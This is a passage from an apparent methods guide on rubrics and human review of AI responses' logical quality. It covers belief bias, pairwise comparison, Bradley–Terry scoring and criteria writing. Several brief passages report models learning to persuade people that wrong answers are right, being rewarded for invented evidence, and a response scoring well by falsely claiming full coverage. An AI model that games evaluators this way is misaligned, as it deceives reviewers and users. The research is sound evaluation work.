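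Hornby found the opposite effect with pictures, where people missed more errors in given information. This may be because readers who see "this stability" go back to the text to find out which stability it means, whereas Hornby's participants saw a picture only briefly. Reviewers can't assume they will catch an error, whether it is in given or new information. The 20% in Response A should be fairly easy to catch because the response is short and presents the figure as given.

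More recent experiments used short stories. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, had 180 people judge whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. In one story, two men watch a card game in a park, and one later wants to return to the chess game. Participants caught 57% of such contradictions, and pictures of the earlier scene made no difference. In a memory test after the last story, participants gave the earlier detail, such as the card game, in about 70% of their answers on the contradictory stories, so forgetting is unlikely to explain all the misses.

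Frick and Schüler also explain that slower reading is not enough, because people tend to slow down at a contradiction but may not become aware of it.

Direct questions seem to help readers notice contradictions. In *Text validation* (2023), readers who judged the consistency of sentences overlooked almost half of the contradictions. When the experimenters turned the same sentences into explicit questions, people did about as well on the contradictory ones as on the consistent ones. This supports giving raters a list of repeated facts to check rather than a general instruction to look for contradictions. For the free-bus pair, the rubric could ask, "What share of the budget do fares provide, each time the response mentions it?" Nobody has shown that the benefit carries over from stories to long reports, but the question takes little time to answer.

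Missed contradictions may also be one reason why Zhao and colleagues' reviewers agreed less on consistency than on any other dimension.

### Can reviewers ignore what they believe?

Rubrics for logical quality often tell reviewers to ignore whether claims are true. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested whether people can do this. They gave students arguments with two premises and a conclusion that was either believable or unbelievable. They told the students to assume that the premises were true and asked whether the conclusion necessarily followed.

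Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. The premises don't entail the obviously true claim that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because they allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

The table shows how often students accepted each kind of conclusion.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
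|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions as often as valid ones. The bias was still large in the third experiment, which used stronger instructions to rely only on the information given.

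Validity still affected the students' judgments. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted far more valid arguments than invalid ones. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two main explanations for this pattern. People may check the logic only if they don't believe the conclusion. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and accept one that is merely compatible with the premises.

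Evans and colleagues had already found a problem with the first explanation. Students who thought aloud went back from the conclusion to the premises only slightly more often when the conclusion was unbelievable (31% of the time, against 27%). *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* later measured how long people looked at each part of an argument. It argues that people process belief and logic in parallel, notice when the two conflict and then need time to resolve it. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) also found, in an experiment with 157 people, that people answered more slowly and less accurately when logic and belief conflicted.

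*More than true or false* describes research suggesting that readers automatically compare new claims with their beliefs as part of understanding them, so an instruction to ignore those beliefs may come too late. Judge models have the same problem. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites several studies in which language models also favoured plausible conclusions.

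In the thinking-aloud records, students who mentioned only the conclusion followed their belief on 73% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 54% for students who worked from the premises to the conclusion. For valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, the figures were 70% and 30%. The students chose their own approach, so these figures don't prove that working from the premises reduced the influence of belief. Still, a form could easily ask reviewers to write down the evidence before the conclusion.

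These experiments are a strict test because background knowledge is irrelevant to deductive validity, but it does matter to inductive strength. A reviewer who knows that few drivers switch to free buses has a good reason to doubt the step from fuller buses to clearer roads, because that knowledge concerns the link between evidence and conclusion. The same reviewer would be showing belief bias if they rejected the step only because they thought free buses were a bad idea. To tell the difference, they can ask whether they would accept the same kind of evidence for a policy they like.

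### Spotting faulty reasoning by models

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied how well people notice planted faults in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one everyday moral scenario with a picture, along with a model's verdict and reasoning. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and then how far they agreed with the verdict.

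| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented details | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Workers who agreed more with the verdict tended to report fewer errors. Park and colleagues don't conclude that agreement made people careless. Finding an error may instead have led people to reject the verdict. The contradictions were easier to find than those in many of the reading experiments, perhaps because the texts were different, and each worker judged only one example.

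The low figure for missing steps should be interpreted cautiously, because some workers may have thought the step was too obvious to mention. Judge models also did worst on missing steps. With a general instruction, they caught 31% of missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of sound examples. With an instruction to look specifically for missing steps, they caught 90% but wrongly flagged 50% of sound examples. Asking reviewers to look for gaps could have the same effect, so they should still apply the stopping rule for missing warrants.

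Ratings also depend on the type of fallacy. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave relatively high ratings for logical accuracy to hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from too few cases, and to false dilemmas, which present two options as the only ones. They gave lower ratings to slippery slopes and appeals to what most people think. Response A bases its ridership forecast on a single city, which is a hasty generalisation that reviewers could easily let pass.

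Errors that reviewers miss affect models trained on the reviewers' verdicts. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

### Three ways to handle facts

A designer can exclude facts from the rubric, as Zhao and colleagues did. This is the cheapest option because reviewers don't need to know the subject or search for sources. But because of belief bias, reviewers' opinions about the facts will probably still influence their logic scores, without leaving any record. The overall verdict is also risky to use by itself, because a response full of false claims can win.

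Another option is to give reviewers a list of checked facts. Everyone then works from the same information, and a reviewer with a mistaken belief can correct it. But checking the claims in a 3,000-word report takes a lot of work. Reviewers may also trust any claim that isn't on the list, and knowing that a conclusion is false could make them harsher on the reasoning behind it.

The third possibility is to judge truth as a separate dimension. This records factual errors and lets the designer decide how much they count. It takes more time, and reviewers need either expertise or a way to look things up. Scoring truth separately also doesn't ensure that reviewers judge the logic independently, since a reviewer who has just found several false claims may no longer read the argument fairly.

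For verdicts used to train or rank models, the third option, judging logic first and checking facts afterwards, is usually the best. Reviewers would judge the logic as if the evidence were true, record their verdicts, and not change them after checking the facts. If the budget allows, different people could check the facts.

### A faultless argument from a false premise

Suppose a new version of Response A gives the fare figure as 8% both times and adds, "In a survey of that city's new passengers, most had previously driven." This removes the contradiction and supplies the warrant that the congestion argument lacked. If the survey doesn't exist, the reasoning is no worse, but the official would be acting on made-up evidence.

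Raters using a rubric that excludes factual accuracy could prefer this version to Response B. Training a model on that preference would reward it for inventing evidence for its argument. Lowering the reasoning score would be a poor solution, because the reasoning itself is good and an honest response that reasoned the same way from a real survey would also be penalised.

The reviewer should leave the logic verdict unchanged, record the false premise under facts and note which conclusions rely on it. They can then correct the premise and check which conclusions still follow. If the true fare figure were 9% rather than 8%, the city could still afford the change, so the error would be minor. Without the survey, nothing supports the claim that congestion will fall, and the overall verdict should reflect that.

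Sometimes a reviewer is sure that a conclusion is false but can't find the false premise. Evans and colleagues point out that a deductively valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, or premises that can't all be true. So if the argument is valid, the reviewer should recheck the premises. An inductive argument, however, may have no fault, because good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion.

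## Comparing, scoring and combining verdicts

Reviewers can compare two responses directly, or score each one separately and see which scores higher. The two methods don't always favour the same response. A rubric with several dimensions also needs a way to combine the verdicts on each dimension into an overall one.

### The case for comparing

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) discusses comparing pairs of weights, shades of grey, handwriting specimens and English compositions. A person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions doesn't always give the same answer, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the two are in perceived quality. The gap is larger if the person prefers one specimen 95% of the time than if they prefer it 55% of the time.

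Comparing can also cancel out some errors. In one of Thurstone's examples, a person in a generous mood sees both handwriting specimens as slightly better than usual. The mood would raise both scores but might not change which specimen the person prefers.

Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* that raters who don't know a subject may be unsure which label to choose on a scale. Raters also rarely see the steps on a scale as equal, so an average of their scores can mislead.

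Researchers in education have used comparisons to grade essays. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that comparison is more reliable than rubrics for grading complex work, and that raters find it less demanding.

### The case for scoring

Scores on separate criteria can show a developer what to fix, for example when a response loses most of its points on warrants. Anyone who doubts a score can check it against the criterion. Comparing the responses on each dimension gives some of this detail, but it doesn't show whether the better response is good.

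Some qualities are easier to judge in a single response than in a comparison. In pilot studies for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked people which of two model replies was a more reasonable way to continue a conversation. People struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. A reply either made sense at that point in the conversation or it didn't, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no rating.

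The models all received similar yes-or-no ratings for reasonableness, and a question that nearly every response passes can't show which response is best. For logical quality, a yes-or-no question suits minimum requirements, such as whether a response answers the query at all, while a comparison suits matters of degree, such as which response has the better warrants.

### A direct test with 51 lawyers

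Testing which method measures quality better is hard because a researcher needs to know the right answer without using either method. Yang and colleagues solved this by deliberately producing responses of different quality. They took 30 realistic legal tasks, such as analysing a court's order or revising a contract clause, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses at excellent, good and intermediate levels. The instructions set the level for six qualities at once, including analytical depth, completeness and clarity of reasoning.

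The reviewers were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one response from each level and either scored all three with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task or compared each pair, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
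|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the judgements on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate: how often the response from the higher level won | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rubric's win rate, the response with the higher total score wins, and equal scores count as half a win. Guessing would give a win rate of 0.5.

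Comparisons did better than scores on both measures and took less than half the time. The gap in win rates was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience (0.557 against 0.506). All eight judge models also had a higher win rate when they compared responses than when they scored them.

### How 0.669 becomes 0.908

The lawyers chose the intended response only two-thirds of the time, although the correlation of 0.908 suggests near-perfect performance. Most of the difference comes from pooling.

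Each task had about 17 comparisons per pair of levels. If each comparison independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The actual results were close to this. The pooled comparisons ranked excellent above good in 83% of tasks, good above intermediate in 93%, and excellent above intermediate in 97%.

The measure also makes the results look more extreme. With only three levels and no ties, the correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A task scores 1 whenever the pooled order is right, even if the majorities were narrow.

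Pooling works if the lawyers' individual errors tend to cancel out, but it can't correct errors they share. Even after pooling, the average rubric scores put any two levels in the right order in only 53% to 60% of tasks. On single criteria that award points, about three-quarters of the comparisons between responses from different levels were ties. If both responses earn the same points on a criterion, asking more lawyers to apply it won't separate them.

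The pooled figure is relevant for ranking models with thousands of votes, but the win rate is a better guide for labeling a single pair of responses. By the same calculation, a majority of three reviewers would be right about 74% of the time.

### Length and the limits of the test

The lawyers may have been responding partly to length. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the response from the higher level was also longer. To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The model rewrote the weaker response to be longer than the excellent one, which stayed the same. The excellent response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

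To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent response exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* is the effect of everything else, then:

before: 50% + *Q* + *L* = 70.3%

after: 50% + *Q* − *L* = 43.7%

This gives an *L* of 13.3 percentage points and a *Q* of 7.0. The excellent responses won 20.3 points more often than chance, so length accounts for about 66% of that advantage. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%. If the two responses had been equally long, the excellent one would have won about 57% of the time.

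This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased towards length, because a longer legal analysis may cover more. The new versions may also have differed from the old ones in more than length.

Other rubrics might have done better, since these may have been a poor match for the differences the researchers created. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items corresponded to one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether a response mentions certain points will often miss differences in depth of reasoning.

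The lawyers also used the rubrics only to score single responses. The results are therefore a reason not to choose a winner by adding up each response's points, but they don't show that reviewers should compare responses without a rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons, which is what Zhao and colleagues do.

### From win rates to strength gaps

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability of winning, also works in reverse. If *p* is the share of votes that one response wins, then:

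strength gap = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Win rate | Strength gap |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.542 | 0.17 |
| 0.669 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |

The lawyers' win rate of 0.669 thus corresponds to a strength gap of about 0.70. This figure is only a summary, since they compared many pairs with different gaps.

Gaps between scores add up, so a developer can estimate how two responses compare even if nobody has judged them side by side. If Response A leads B by 0.70 and B leads C by 0.70, A should lead C by 1.40 and beat it about 80% of the time.

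But the gap measures how predictably people prefer one response, not how much better it is. Suppose two reports are identical except for a minor arithmetic error in one. Nearly every reviewer who notices it will prefer the other report, so the gap will be large even though the difference in quality is small.

Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* illustrates with three specimens how two differences in quality can produce the same win rate of 0.71 even though one is one and a half times as large as the other. This can happen because people's impressions of some specimens vary more than their impressions of others.

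The formula also fails if a response wins every vote, because no finite gap gives a probability of 100%. Gienapp and colleagues avoid this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real one.

### Ties and strength of preference

Yang and colleagues told their lawyers to choose a response "even if it feels like a coin toss", to get the most information from each vote. This does little harm when there are many votes, because the arbitrary choices roughly cancel out, but with one vote per pair, nobody can tell an arbitrary choice from a firm preference.

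Forcing reviewers to pick a winner is riskier on separate dimensions than on the overall verdict. A reviewer who sees no difference in local coherence but has to choose will probably pick the response they like better overall, which adds to the halo effect. A rubric should therefore allow ties on every dimension.

To analyse ties, Gienapp and colleagues use an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula by Rao and Kupper. It assumes that people can't tell two items apart if the difference between them is too small. If *t* is this threshold, then:

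probability that a reviewer prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a* + *t*))

Swapping *a* and *b* gives the probability that they prefer B, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With a threshold of 0.5, two equally strong responses each win 38% of the time and tie 24%. If A leads by 0.70, A wins 55% of the time, B wins 23%, and they tie 22%.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* uses a simpler calculation that counts each tie as one win for each side. Ten ties are therefore treated the same as ten wins for each response, so the result doesn't distinguish reviewers who can't see a difference from reviewers who strongly disagree.

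Zhao and colleagues instruct their judge model, LogicJudge, to mark a tie on each dimension as either "both good" or "both bad". Chatbot Arena also distinguishes these two kinds of tie.

A strength-of-preference scale also records how much better one response is, for example "slightly better" or "clearly better". Reviewers may interpret these words differently, as they do with scores, so the rubric should define them. "Clearly better" could mean that the difference would affect whether the reader can rely on the response. By this definition, Response B to the free-bus query is clearly better on consistency, while Response A is only slightly better on task alignment.

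### Comparing more than a thousand arguments

The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of responses. Ten responses need ten scores but form 45 pairs. At the lawyers' median speeds, scoring all ten would take 47 minutes and comparing every pair would take 86, even though one comparison is faster than scoring one response.

Gienapp and colleagues wanted to rank many arguments without comparing every pair, so they divided the arguments on a topic into groups and arranged the groups in a ring. They compared each argument with every other argument in its own group and in the two neighbouring groups. With 32 arguments in eight groups of four, this takes 176 comparisons instead of 496.

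A test of the design used Habernal and Gurevych's collection, which has five votes for every pair, or 2,480 votes for 32 arguments. Rankings from 368 votes correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from all the votes, and rankings from 176 votes correlated at 0.82. For a given number of votes, covering more pairs worked slightly better than asking several people about the same pair.

The team then collected 41,859 judgements of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from debate websites. Online workers answered a separate question for each of three qualities:

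- logical: "Which text has the better logical structure?"
- rhetorical: "Which text has the better style of speech?"
- dialectical: "Which text would be more useful in a debate?"

The researchers report a saving of 93% over collecting five votes for every pair. They compared only about a third of the pairs, but most of the saving came from asking one worker about each pair instead of five. With one vote per pair, nobody can measure how far workers agree. The collection gives every argument a precise score, but it can't show whether different workers would have judged logical structure the same way.

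The comparisons also cost more than scoring would have, at about $269 for each quality. The researchers estimate that five workers could have scored every argument on a scale for about $150, but they considered the extra detail worth the money.

### From eight verdicts to one

Suppose a reviewer comparing the two free-bus responses decides the close calls in favor of Response A. Response A then wins on task alignment, global coherence and concept introduction. Response B wins on consistency, evidence, warrants and qualifiers, and the two tie on local coherence.

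The simplest rule is to count wins, which makes Response B the winner by 4 to 3. But a designer could reasonably merge evidence, warrants and qualifiers into one dimension called "argument". Response A would then win 3 to 2, even though the responses and the reviewer's opinion of them are the same.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per dimension | 3 | 4 | B |
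| One point per dimension, with the last three merged | 3 | 2 | A |
| One point per layer of the rubric | 2 | 1 | A |
| Two points for a clear lead, one for a slight lead | 3 | 6 | B |
| Two points for a clear lead, one for a slight lead, with the last three merged | 3 | 4 | B |

The last two rows assume that Response B leads clearly on consistency, warrants and the merged dimension, and that every other lead is slight. Recording the strength of each preference makes the result less sensitive to how the designer divides the dimensions, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the designer also chooses to give a clear lead two points.

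Weights let a designer make these choices openly. If the official will spend public money based on the recommendation, warrants might count three times as much as concept introduction. The designer should set the weights before seeing any verdicts, because someone who has seen them can easily find weights that favour a preferred response.

Gienapp and colleagues tried to derive a rule from their data. The three qualities in their study rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.63. A statistical analysis found that one common factor explained 73% of the variation and that the three qualities contributed to it about equally. The researchers therefore gave the qualities equal influence and treated the scores as the sides of a box, with overall quality as the diagonal:

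overall quality = √(logical² + rhetorical² + dialectical²)

However, qualities that vary together aren't necessarily equally important, and no one in the study judged overall quality directly. The formula also favours arguments with uneven scores. An argument that scores 3 for logic, style and usefulness gets 5.2 overall, while one that scores 1 for logic, 5 for style and 3 for usefulness gets 5.9, although both sets of scores add up to 9. A rubric for logical quality should not let a high style score make up for poor logic.

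A gate is a minimum requirement that other strengths can't make up for, such as addressing the query. A designer might add another gate for contradictions that affect the main conclusion, and Response A would fail it. But reviewers often disagree about consistency, so a second reviewer should confirm the contradiction before it decides the comparison.

The last option is free judgement, in which the reviewer sees all the verdicts and decides how much each one matters. Zhao and colleagues used this method. It lets a reviewer treat a contradiction about the total cost as more serious than one about the colour of the buses, which no fixed weight can do. But reviewers can also be swayed by qualities the rubric excludes, such as an attractive style, without anyone noticing.

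For most comparisons of logical quality, free judgement with a written reason is the best default. The designer can keep the gate for responses that don't address the query, and use the count of dimensions won as a check. A reviewer who prefers the response that won fewer dimensions should explain which difference outweighed the others. In the free-bus pair, a reviewer who chose Response A would have to explain why its directness matters more than its contradictory figures and missing warrant.

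Judge models need a similar check. In the final stage of LogicJudge's training, Zhao and colleagues rewarded it for a correct overall verdict, provided its output had the right format, but not for correct verdicts on the eight dimensions. Its overall verdict could therefore be right even if its verdicts on those dimensions are not the real reasons for it.

### What predicts people's overall preferences

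Another way to choose weights is to find the ones that best predict people's choices. Jahan and colleagues did this for the nine aspects of long answers that they scored. For each pair of answers, they multiplied the difference in scores on each aspect by a weight, added up the results, and adjusted the weights to predict which answer people preferred.

The weights were 0.59 for coherence, 0.41 for completeness and 0.17 for conciseness. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that scores a point higher on coherence has about a 64% chance of being preferred. Factuality, whose influence the researchers call moderate, had a weight of only 0.05.

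Relevance had a weight of −0.31, but this may not mean that people prefer irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may have received high relevance scores but lost the comparison. The weight could also be negative because the aspects overlap. An answer that covers the whole question is usually relevant too, so the weight for completeness may already include most of the benefit of relevance.

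A simple weighted sum with these weights correctly predicted the preferred answer in 68% of new pairs, about as often as the 2024 language model GPT-4o did as a judge (69%).

The weights describe what people chose, which may not be what a rubric designer wants to reward. A designer who copied them would give almost no credit for accurate facts and would penalise relevance. The weights are more useful for learning what reviewers respond to than for deciding what a rubric should measure.

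### When three responses form a cycle

Counting dimensions has another weakness that appears only with three or more responses. Suppose a third response to the free-bus query, Response C, gives its verdict in the second sentence. It has the best warrants of the three, but it contradicts itself more often than Response A.

| Dimension | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | A | C | B |
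| Consistency | B | A | C |
| Warrants | C | B | A |

B beats A on consistency and warrants, A beats C on task alignment and consistency, and C beats B on task alignment and warrants. Each pair has a winner by two criteria to one, but no response beats both of the others.

The cycle comes from the counting rule, not from a mistake by the reviewer, whose ranking on each dimension is consistent. Weighting the dimensions doesn't remove the cycle unless one dimension counts for at least as much as the other two together.

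Scoring every response on a common scale and adding up the points avoids the problem, because three totals can always be ranked, though some may tie. But this brings back the difficulties of scoring.

A cycle, in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, is a problem for anyone who trains a reward model. The model gives each response a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce all three results. If the results are equally decisive, the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three responses the same score, and a developer who sees only the scores might conclude that the responses are equally good in every way.

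Judge models also produce cycles when they give only overall verdicts. In tests by Jahan and colleagues on sets of three answers, GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of sets, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. Without separate verdicts on each dimension, it is impossible to tell whether a cycle reflects a real trade-off between qualities or inconsistent judging.

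## Writing criteria that reviewers can apply

Reviewers' verdicts are worth combining only if the reviewers judged the same thing. The question "Which response reasons better?" doesn't ensure this, because one reviewer could reasonably compare the evidence while another compares the order of the ideas.

### Three kinds of criteria

A designer can make the question more precise with any of these:

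- general criteria, which have the same wording for every query;
- question-specific criteria, which someone writes for one query before seeing any responses to it;
- pair-specific criteria, which someone writes for one query after seeing the two responses.

The table shows "Which response reasons better?" rewritten in each form for the free-bus query. Every version focuses on warrants, because a single item can't cover all of reasoning.

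| | General | Question-specific | Pair-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which response better explains why its evidence supports its conclusions? | Which response better explains why free fares would, or would not, reduce congestion? | Response A expects less congestion because ridership rose elsewhere. Response B expects little change because few new passengers had driven. Which better explains why its evidence matters for traffic? |
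| Good example | Gives a reason that links the evidence to the conclusion | Says which trips free buses would replace | Says that traffic falls only if new passengers stop driving |
| Bad example | Lists facts and then states a conclusion | Lists the benefits of free buses and then announces clearer roads | Treats a rise in ridership as a fall in traffic |
| Where to look | The sentences around each main conclusion | The sentences just before any claim about congestion | The third and fourth sentences of both responses |

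General criteria take the least work to write, but reviewers still have to work out which conclusions matter. Question-specific criteria specify those conclusions in advance, and one set works for every response to the query. Pair-specific criteria can point reviewers to the exact sentences, but every pair needs its own set. To cover eight dimensions for the 262 test queries and 1,572 pairs that Zhao and colleagues used, a designer would need 8 general items, 2,096 question-specific items or 12,576 pair-specific items.

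*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether question-specific criteria are worth the extra work. Experts chose the better of two research reports, and a judge model scored each report against a set of criteria. The researchers counted how often the experts' choice had the higher score.

| Criteria | Pairs ranked as the experts ranked them |
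|---|---|
| General, written by people | 48.8% |
| Question-specific, written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Question-specific, written by a model trained on experts' preferences | 65.7% |

The general criteria did no better than chance. The criteria GPT-5 wrote added almost nothing, since it reached 60.3% when it scored the reports without any criteria. The trained model did better, but it learned from the same group of experts and may have picked up their tastes. The experts also chose reports by overall preference, not by the quality of the logic.

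### How a model writes pair-specific criteria

Zhao and colleagues argue that no fixed wording can settle how much evidence a report needs or which steps it must spell out, because this depends on the query. They therefore had a model, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, write new criteria for every pair:

1. The model reads the query, both reports and the definitions of the eight dimensions.
2. For each dimension, it writes a question that compares the two reports. The question has to name the actual claim at issue and the aspect of logic to compare. The instructions rule out vague questions such as "Is it reasonable?"
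3. It writes a good example and a bad example, which must both concern the point in the question.
4. It adds a hint about what to look for, such as a reference to a study or a sentence that links two paragraphs.
5. Before using the criteria, each reviewer checks that the question fits its dimension, the examples fit the question, and the hint leads to something they can inspect. If an entry fails, the reviewer flags it and the model writes a new one.

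Zhao and colleagues compared samples from three models and chose the one whose criteria were clearest and best fitted the dimensions. All of its output followed the required format, but a correctly formatted criterion can still unfairly favour one of the reports, and the reviewers did not check for this.

### Can criteria steer reviewers to an answer?

The pair-specific examples in the free-bus table show how this could happen. The good example is nearly a summary of Response B, and the bad example describes Response A. A reviewer could pick the winner by matching the examples to the responses, without thinking about traffic.

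The choice of question can have the same effect. Here are two possible items for the evidence dimension:

- Which response better supports its claim about congestion with a measured result from a city of similar size?
- Which response better supports its claim about congestion with evidence on how new passengers used to travel?

Both items follow the writing rules. Three reviewers would probably all agree on Response A for the first and Response B for the second, but the person or model that wrote each item would have decided the result.

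The main objection to pair-specific criteria is that a writer who has read both responses may already prefer one, and can pass that preference on to every reviewer through the criteria. Zhao and colleagues' reviewers agreed with each other slightly more when using pair-specific criteria than when using general ones, but agreement would also rise if the criteria biased them toward the same response.

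Their results for judge models have a similar weakness. The judge models matched the human verdicts more often when they used pair-specific criteria. But the people had used pair-specific criteria too, so hints in those criteria could have led both to the same answer.

However, writers who see the responses can write criteria for flaws they would not have predicted. Someone who has read only the free-bus query, for example, would not expect a response to give two different figures for the same fares. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of flawed responses that pass because the criteria omit an essential requirement or state it too loosely.

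Several experiments could show how much steering takes place:

- Blind criteria: one person writes criteria from the query alone, and another writes them after reading both responses. Separate groups of reviewers use each set. If the groups reach the same verdicts, seeing the responses did not steer them much.
- Different authors: two people each read both responses and write their own criteria. If reviewers agree within each group but not between groups, the verdict depends on who wrote the criteria.
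- Planted defects: a researcher damages one part of a good response and asks reviewers to compare the two versions. Here the correct answer is known, so the experiment measures accuracy as well as agreement.

Zhao and colleagues planted defects, but only judge models compared the damaged and undamaged versions. A model wrote the criteria after reading both versions, so its questions could refer directly to the defects. To test whether criteria steer judges, someone who had not seen the damaged version would have to write them.

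Until someone runs these experiments with human reviewers, a compromise seems safest. The designer can write the questions and examples from the query alone, then add pointers to the relevant sentences in both responses. Reviewers also need space to record faults that the questions don't cover.

### Human-written and model-written criteria

If criteria have to come from the query alone, it matters who writes them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses on subjects including general conversation, science, programming and safety. For each query, people wrote two to ten yes-or-no questions as criteria.

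Two people experienced in evaluating language models then judged a random 100 of the pairs, using human-written criteria and criteria written by Google's Gemini. Gemini also judged the same pairs.

| Who judged the pairs | Accuracy with human-written criteria | Accuracy with model-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. The 31-point difference for people is too large to be due to chance across the 100 pairs, but two people can't represent reviewers in general.

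One prompt shows how model-written criteria can fail. The user asked for a program that would translate every SQL database query into the language of a different kind of database. The human-written criteria rewarded a response for admitting that this was unrealistic and saying which queries it would handle. The model-written criteria required particular programming tools that the user hadn't mentioned. Under those criteria, a response that falsely claimed to handle every query scored higher than an honest partial solution.

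### Did the test favour the human criteria?

The correct answers were human preferences from existing datasets. The people who wrote the criteria saw only the query, so they could not directly tailor their questions to the preferred response.

But the human-written criteria also had the advantage of a drafting and review process that the model's criteria did not go through. Two people drafted each set separately, a senior reviewer merged the drafts, and the team tried some of the criteria on other responses. Similarly, in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), only the clinicians' criteria had to pass a validation check before use.

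The choice of pairs also made the task harder for models. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had better formatting or sounded more confident. They also included pairs on which judge models had made several reasoning errors. The difference between human and model criteria might be smaller on ordinary pairs.

Finally, people supplied both the criteria and the correct answers, so the two may reflect the same tastes. One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written criteria required the response to ask for the rate rather than guess it, and the correct answer was the response that asked. Some users would prefer a calculation with a stated assumption of 3%, so accuracy on such a pair means agreement with one view of what users want.

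The test therefore shows that poor criteria can mislead careful people, but the 31-point difference is not a reliable estimate of how much better people are than models at writing criteria. The difference also doesn't apply directly to Zhao and colleagues' method, because the model in this test had not seen the responses.

### Are model-written criteria worse than none?

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites these results as evidence that poor criteria can be worse than having none. The test with people can't confirm or refute this, because they never judged the pairs without criteria. When Zhang and colleagues compared seven judge models with and without criteria of their own, all seven did better with the criteria, usually by two to six points.

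*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results on the same benchmark. GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate with its own criteria (60.3%) than without any (61.1%). On safety questions, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 48.8%.

They argue that model-written criteria are weak because models describe what any good response would have, such as clarity, when a comparison needs criteria that separate two similar responses. They built a shared bank of criteria by asking a model what distinguished the better response in thousands of pairs. For each new query, software picked six criteria from the bank without using the responses. Accuracy rose to 82.8%, almost the same as with human-written criteria (83.1%).

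This suggests that criteria can separate close responses without being written for each pair. However, the bank's training pairs came from one of the benchmark's source collections. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping texts, but the bank may still reflect the preferences of that collection's labellers.

Models can write a useful first draft of the criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared scores based on model-written criteria with scores based on human-written ones and found only moderate correlations, from 0.33 to 0.55. The correlation was highest when the model was shown existing criteria for similar queries. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a way to improve model-written criteria automatically, but still recommends that experts always review the result.

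### People change their criteria as they grade

Even experts may not know what they want until they see some responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool for checking a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants chose criteria, with suggestions from the tool, and marked outputs as good or bad.

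Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began with a rule that every item must be a proper noun, such as "Nike". After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted it to apply only to most items.

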